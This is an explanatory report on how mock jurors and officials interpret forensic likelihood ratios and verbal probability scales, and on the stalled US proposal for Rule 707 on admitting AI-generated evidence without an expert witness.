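Mitchell said that the two strongest rebuttals completely neutralized the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. That outcome is good only if the prosecution's examiner is wrong, and jurors who can't compare the prints themselves don't know whether he is. Published studies can support what the expert who explained the general risk of error said, so the fall from 76 to 58 percent is the best sign of jurors correcting an excessive belief. But that correction depends on the defense having an expert, and public defenders often can't find or pay for one.

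### Likelihood ratios in numbers and words

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers on how people without statistical training understand likelihood ratios. Most of the papers measured people's beliefs before and after they heard the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the *effective likelihood ratio*, the weight a listener gave the evidence. Someone who moves from 20 percent (odds of 0.25) to 60 percent (odds of 1.5) has used a ratio of 6, even if the expert gave a different number.

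People gave the evidence far less weight than the expert's likelihood ratio warranted. When the expert reported a ratio of a million, the median ratio implied by people's change in belief was often below ten. If they discounted the reported ratio only because laboratories make mistakes, an implied ratio of ten would mean they expected laboratories to wrongly link about one innocent person in ten to the crime.

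Listeners may also sort likelihood ratios into "small" and "large". In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants gave about the same weight to 5 and 55, and about the same to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. Treating very large ratios alike does little harm, since possible laboratory mistakes make them nearly equivalent. But treating 5 and 55 alike is an error, because starting from even odds, 5 gives a probability of 83 percent and 55 gives 98 percent.

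Words avoid some errors and cause others. Laboratories often replace the number with a phrase from a verbal scale, in which "moderate support", for example, might stand for ratios from 10 to 100. Martire and colleagues found that "weak or limited" support for guilt made many people think guilt *less* likely. The share who made this mistake depended on the format:

| Format | Took weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence |
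|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Mark on a line | 38% |
| Phrase with the whole scale | 32% |
| Number alone | 13% |

In an experiment by Thompson and Newman, 86 percent of people who read a likelihood ratio accepted at least one statement containing the prosecutor's fallacy, against 26 percent of those who read a phrase. This suggested that numbers encourage the fallacy, but in a later study by Bali and colleagues, 84 percent of those given a phrase accepted it too. People may just have agreed with sentences that resembled the testimony. When researchers instead inferred the fallacy from people's own estimates, the rate was between 2 and 17 percent.

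A quick lesson from an expert is unlikely to fix this. In two experiments by Nance and Morris, a chart for converting starting beliefs into final ones did not bring people closer to the right answer. Thompson and colleagues (2025) did not find convincing evidence that an explanation helped either. Among participants who heard one, 3 percent updated correctly, compared with 0.7 percent of those who did not. These figures exclude people who started with even odds, because their correct answer would be the same as the answer produced by the fallacy.

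Some of the apparent underweighting comes from how the experiments were designed. If researchers ask for whole percentages from 1 to 99, the largest effective ratio a participant can express is 99 × 99 = 9,801, even when the reported ratio is a million. Several studies asked about guilt, although the ratio concerned only who left the trace. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't establish which format is best. They still recommend numbers for future experiments, because a phrase has a definite meaning only if a scale assigns numbers to it.

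| Format | Effect on verdicts | Did listeners move toward the right weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Softer wording | None, except for "cannot exclude" | No, because good and bad methods get the same discount |
| Admission of possible error, no rate | Not tested here; ratings fell | Sometimes too far |
| Error rate in the judge's instructions | Fewer convictions for fingerprints, not for voice | Probably, for a method they overtrust |
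| Examiners' test results | Mostly studied through ratings | Yes, though perhaps by repeating the percentage |
| Likelihood ratio | Mostly studied through beliefs | No, they used far too little of it |
| Opposing expert | Large fall in convictions | Only if the opposing expert is right |

### A machine's accusation of lying

Thompson and colleagues' 2025 experiment closely resembles a trial with software evidence, since the expert testified on video about a voice comparison and explained the technology behind the ratio. Participants who found the witness more credible and the method more valid gave the ratio more weight. That is reasonable, but it means a confident witness can make a poor program seem more credible.

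*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how people respond to AI verdicts presented without a witness. Participants judged whether each of ten statements was truthful or deceptive. Beside each statement they saw an AI verdict on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), with scores further from zero indicating greater confidence. Participants wrongly rejected the AI's verdict when it confidently accused someone of lying. The AI was fictitious, and participants were not told how often it was right.

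This goes against the public defenders' impression that jurors are uncritical of software. However, the participants could read each statement and form their own opinion, which a juror can't do with a DNA mixture or a location report. The participants also saw the output without an expert to vouch for it.

### What mock juries leave out

Participants in these experiments usually sit alone at a computer, read a page or two and earn very little. Garrett and Mitchell paid each participant 25 or 50 cents, and nearly 500 of the 1,252 people in their first experiment lived in India. Real jurors hear witnesses for days, then deliberate until they agree. In all 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, researchers recorded individual answers, and only two papers presented the evidence in a form other than writing.

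Deliberation could correct a mistake if one juror explains it, or spread it if a persuasive juror is wrong. Martin and Moore, of the US National Institute of Justice, describe research by Schweitzer on how jurors' impressions of bite-mark and fingerprint testimony change as they deliberate. Schweitzer thought jurors' existing attitudes to each method might explain his findings.

Verdicts also depend on more than the evidence. Two people who both put the chance of guilt at 85 percent may vote differently because one worries more about convicting the innocent. CSAFE reports this pattern in the experiment on error rates. A change in verdicts therefore can't show by itself that people understood the evidence better.

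Garrett, Scurich and Crozier had about 200 people per version, so they could easily have missed a true difference of less than about ten percentage points between two phrases. Still, the finding that jurors interpret most phrases for a match alike is fairly secure, because different researchers have repeated it with fingerprints and bullets. The conviction rates shouldn't be applied to real trials.

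### What "likely" means in two government scales

Ministers and officials read reports under better conditions than jurors and can ask questions, but the reports express uncertainty mostly in words. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbors a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official responsible for such estimates, had meant about a 65 percent chance. He later wrote that when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

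Two well-known scales now assign numbers to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets one for its authors, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the other for US intelligence analysts.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
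| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A climate author would call an event with a probability of 85 percent "likely", while an intelligence analyst would call it "very likely". An official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale applies. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" formally includes 99 percent, although authors normally choose the strongest term they can support.

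The IPCC's guidance and ICD 203 both separate the probability of an event from the quality of the knowledge behind the estimate. IPCC authors rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because a reader may take "high confidence" to mean that the event is very likely.

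### How the IPCC marked down its models

The IPCC's 2013 report projected warming for 2081–2100, compared with 1986–2005, if emissions stayed very high. The climate models averaged 3.7°C, with a 5–95 percent range of 2.6 to 4.8°C. Read literally, that range has a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer, which is "very likely" on the panel's scale, but the panel rated it only "likely".

They did this because the spread between models measures how much the models disagree, which isn't the same as how wrong they could be. Modeling groups share ideas and code, and all of them may leave out the same process. The downgrade can be turned into numbers by assuming a bell curve. For a 5–95 percent range, the half-width of 1.1°C is 1.64 standard deviations:

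standard deviation = 1.1 / 1.64 ≈ 0.67°C

If the same range has only a 66 percent chance of being right, the half-width is 0.95 standard deviations:

standard deviation = 1.1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.15°C

The authors therefore allowed for up to about 1.7 times as much uncertainty as the models showed. On that reading, a true 90 percent range would be about 1.8 to 5.6°C.

The authors received a result from their models, judged it too certain, and reported it with less confidence. The FBI's hair examiners did the opposite. The authors explained the change in a note to the table of results, so a reader could see both the models' range and what the authors thought of it. They chose the size of the reduction by judgment, not with a formula, and a reader who wanted the 90 percent range had to work it out. For its 2021 report, the panel combined models with other evidence, including the warming already observed,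 and gave "very likely" ranges for future temperature.

### Readers pull the words toward the middle

Readers can misinterpret expressions of uncertainty even when writers choose them carefully. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the terms were meant to convey. The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely." Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change.

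Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. When they printed the numerical range beside the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people's interpretations were closer to the intended meaning, and people distinguished the terms better.

Authors and readers can each reduce the certainty of a climate projection. The authors lower "very likely" to "likely" for good reason, but readers then take "likely" to mean something nearer to even odds, which is unjustified.

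Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people online. Without guidance, 32 percent of answers agreed with the official ranges, compared with 66 percent when the range appeared in brackets in the sentence itself. A table that people could open with a click, or a range that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, made little difference, so a definition of "likely" in an appendix probably won't help a busy minister either.

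Readers can also check analysts' accuracy later if forecasts give probabilities as numbers instead of phrases like "serious possibility". Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated, and their errors were mostly from expressing too little certainty.

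### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, as experts often fear. The experiments used facts such as unemployment and migration figures, and one ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A vague statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more.

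Giving a range can sometimes even increase trust. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) showed a national sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction came with a best and a worst case. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. This seems to give experts a reason to leave out doubts that a range can't express.

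A witness in court faces a harder choice than a statistics office, because admitting possible error rightly lowers the weight of the evidence. Experiments disagree on whether experts are more persuasive if they wait until cross-examination to admit it. In Garrett and Mitchell's second experiment, ratings of guilt were lowest when the examiner admitted the risk of error only under cross-examination, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In Koehler's 2011 experiment on shoeprints, an expert who volunteered the risk was less persuasive, while risks revealed in cross-examination had no effect.

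## The proposed US rule on AI evidence offered without an expert

In most of the experiments on mock jurors, an expert reported the forensic result, so a lawyer could ask that expert about mistakes. US evidence rules can allow a party to present an AI program's conclusion to a jury without an expert witness. Since 2023, a committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence has been working on this problem. Its proposed Rule 707 would require AI output to pass the same reliability test as an expert's opinion.

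### What Rule 702 doesn't clearly reach

Rule 702, which was tightened in 2023, requires the side offering an expert to show the judge that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI tool, the judge examines the tool too. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert relied on software that gave each patent an "impact" score. He couldn't explain how the software calculated the scores, and the court excluded his testimony.

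In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), describes two ways around this test. A party can offer the output directly, with a written certificate that an electronic process produced it. Or it can call a lay witness who merely "pressed the button", such as an officer who ran a face recognition search but doesn't know how the system works.

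In an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Authentication requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is, and a printout can be authentic and wrong. Lay witnesses may not give opinions that require specialized knowledge, but an officer can attribute the opinion to the program. The hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, applies only to statements by people.

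The gap concerns conclusions, which most computer records don't contain. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, gave the committee the example of software that copies the contents of a phone. A plain copy may need no expert. But if investigators then use an AI tool to infer from the messages who was working with whom, the tool is doing an analyst's job, and Owens wanted the court to test it as it would an analyst.

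### From two sentences to a full rule

The version published for comment in August 2025 had two sentences. The first applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The second exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026:

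| | Published August 2025, with the drafters' note as expanded that November | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated evidence" equivalent to expert testimony | AI output equivalent to expert testimony |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Expert | Not required, though the note expects reliability to be hard to show without one | Ordinarily required to show the judge that the output is reliable |
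| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the note | Required before the output is admissible |
| Points for the judge to examine | Training data, validation | Training data, validation, records, independent evaluation, access for the opponent |

The drafters' note, which guides judges but isn't part of the rule, sets out what a judge should examine. A judge should ask whether the system's training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. If police had used a face recognition program on a blurry still, tests on sharp passport photos would be weak validation.

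The redraft's note also tells judges to find out what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anybody can reproduce or audit the output. This wording came from a lawyer's public comment. Cybercheck, the location program that kept no record of its sources, would have failed on this point, but Rule 707 wouldn't have applied because its creator testified as an expert, which put it under Rule 702.

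Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who had the original idea for the rule, suggested that the judge ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party can get access to it, for example through a research license. She also suggested that the opposing party receive roughly what a human expert would have to disclose about how and why the method works.

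Many AI systems learn their own methods, and nobody can fully explain how they reach a particular result. The note says that in most such cases the judge should find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this with an expert who explains how developers trained the system and with validation studies that show a low error rate.

Testing can be a better guide than an explanation. A legal article quoted in the committee's papers cites the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an untried aircraft with a detailed account of why it is safe or one that has completed 100 flights without such an account. But the test has to resemble the real use. Otherwise, flawed programs could pass, like the COVID-19 ones that learned to recognize children.

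### Redundant, overdue or too broad

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) summarized 59 written comments on the published version. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department opposed any rule, arguing that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the committee had found only a handful of anecdotes about output offered without an expert. It also warned that a witness who relies on an AI tool might need a second expert to vouch for the tool. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association also emphatically opposed the rule as redundant.

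Judges can already insist on an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence, so the rule would change nothing for those who do. But a judge who treats the output as an ordinary computer record can apply the weaker authentication standard, which requires only that a jury could find the item genuine. Rule 707 would require that judge to decide whether the output is more likely than not reliable.

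The concern about a second expert is valid, but it comes from Rule 702. *Jackson* shows that courts already exclude witnesses who can't explain the software behind their opinions.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) considered the rule necessary now. It said prosecutors often call officers to testify who used an investigative tool as they were trained to but don't know how it works. The New York City Bar Association agreed that it was time for the rule, because such evidence is getting more complex and jurors may accept it uncritically. Owens told the committee that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence.

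According to testimony for a January 2026 hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), it is unlikely that anyone would offer AI output without an expert, because doing so would be risky. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also wanted to wait and see what problems arose.

Neither side produced a count, and the shortage of court rulings doesn't show that the practice is rare, because a judge usually rules on evidence only if a lawyer objects. Two Akron juries heard Cybercheck's findings without an objection. Still, the disputed software with the clearest record in US courts, including STRmix, TrueAllele and Cybercheck, was offered with an expert. Much of the harm from face recognition happened before trial, when judges issue warrants, and the federal evidence rules don't apply to warrants. Rule 707 would not have kept the "93% match" out of the application to arrest Robert Dillon, even in a federal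 case.

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" could describe every appliance and software package in use. Other lawyers worried that the rule would cover emails, trucking logs and fetal heart monitors. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, answered that the rule covers only conclusions that would be expert testimony if a person gave them, and a log of driving hours isn't one. He described the published text correctly, but so many lawyers misread it that the committee was right to change the wording.

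The redraft takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" toward goals set by people. The simple statistical formula behind the Dutch police's crime map would probably qualify. A company that sells forensic software could still argue that its product only calculates and isn't AI, and a court would have to settle that before asking whether the product works. Roth wanted the rule to cover any sufficiently analytical conclusion from an algorithm, whatever the technology. The New York City Bar's proposal to distinguish machines that measure from machines that infer would have served that purpose better, since the concern is with inference.

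### Does the output need an expert to vouch for it?

Several opponents feared that the published text would make AI evidence easier to use. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said the text gave parties an incentive to remove experts from trials. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporate defense lawyers and companies, pointed out that the cautions were in the drafters' note, which can't override the rule's words.

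Roth replied that courts can already admit AI conclusions without an expert, and that the rule would add a requirement. She is right about the law, because nothing in the published text would admit output that other rules exclude. The critics may still be right about how lawyers would behave, since a party that now hires an expert to be safe could have read the text as official permission to go without one.

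For the redraft, the committee considered three answers to the question of who must vouch for the output:

- An expert must always convince the judge that the output is reliable, but need not appear before the jury.
- An expert must ordinarily do so, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.
- An expert must convince the judge and also testify at trial.

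The ACLU wanted an expert every time AI evidence is offered, because a lay witness doesn't know whether the method is sound and nobody can cross-examine a document, which often comes from the company selling the tool. The Innocence Project wanted a witness who could speak to the system's design, its error rate and its validation for the use in question.

The argument against a strict requirement is that good tests could establish reliability without a person to present them, which may become more common as the technology improves. An expert also costs money, which matters as much to a defendant who wants to use AI evidence as to one fighting it. The committee preferred the second version.

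That compromise is reasonable, because a judge can learn more from a published study of a program's errors than from a witness who has only the developer's manual. Adam Mosher, Cybercheck's creator, testified under oath as a human sponsor and still couldn't say where his program's data came from. But "exceptional circumstances" need to stay rare, or a developer's own test report could become the usual substitute for a witness.

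Three lawyers named Redgrave suggested a broader exclusion, under which AI output could never serve as expert testimony, although human experts could rely on it. Roth objected that their text would exclude a digital thermometer reading unless an expert accompanied it, while a separate clause on "ordinary fact evidence" could readmit almost anything.

Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. An officer could then no longer simply repeat ChatGPT's output, and the party offering it would need a hearsay exception. This would work well for the ChatGPT example but less well for forensic software, since most hearsay exceptions depend on the circumstances in which a person spoke, not on an error rate. Furman's committee had thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examining the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

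### How the proposal stalled

On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed that its changes were too large to adopt without another round of public comment, but decided not to start one yet. Members unanimously chose to discuss the redraft that autumn with AI specialists and practicing lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

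PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* gives October 15 in Boston as the date and place of the committee's next meeting. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October symposium was to consider whether Rule 707 and a draft rule on deepfakes were needed and, if so, how to make them workable.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The article cited worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Shelving the rule would leave each federal judge to decide whether a program's conclusion needs the scrutiny a person's would get. State courts, which hear most criminal trials, often model their rules on the federal ones. Bellin reports that the states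 haven't agreed on a solution of their own.

### What the jury would hear

Even if the rule took effect, an expert could satisfy the judge before trial, perhaps in a written statement, and never testify to the jury. If the jurors then heard the program's conclusion only from the technician who ran it, the expert's doubts would stay in the pretrial file, and the technician couldn't explain them.

Suppose an AI tool reads the messages on a suspect's phone and names the contact who organized a fraud. Researchers test it on 200 phones from solved cases, and it names the right person on 160 of them. The judge finds this good enough and admits the output. At trial, the technician says, "The software identified Ms. Lee as the organizer." The redraft doesn't require anyone to tell the jury that the tool was wrong on one phone in five in testing.

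The true figure could be lower still. Every phone in the test contained the organizer's number, because researchers chose solved cases. If the organizer is among the contacts on only half the phones that police seize, and the tool always names somebody, it will be right

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

of the time. A judge who asked about validation in similar circumstances, as the note recommends, might discover this. The judge could then exclude the output, but the rule doesn't say how to describe it to jurors if it comes in.

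The drafters recognized that jurors would have trouble weighing output they can't question. In their note, they wrote that the judge should consider warning jurors that such evidence is subject to error and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The November 2025 version also included a warning not to assume it was unreliable, which the drafters removed in the redraft.

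The deletion is a mistake if jurors already distrust machines, as people did in the experiment on confident AI accusations of lying. A general warning is also the same for an excellent program and a poor one. The mock-jury experiments suggest that giving jurors an error rate has more effect than giving them a general explanation. A judge who has just read a validation study could include its error rate and test conditions in the warning, but the note does not suggest including either.

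The drafters explained their 2023 amendment on human experts by noting that jurors may be unable to tell when a conclusion goes beyond what the method supports. The redraft of Rule 707 copies the requirement they were explaining, that the evidence reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. A judge could therefore forbid the technician to say "identified" and allow "named as the most likely organizer, in a test where it was right on 80 percent of phones". But the judge would have no guidance on this from the redraft's note, which discusses at length whether to admit an output and never mentions how firmly a witness may state it.
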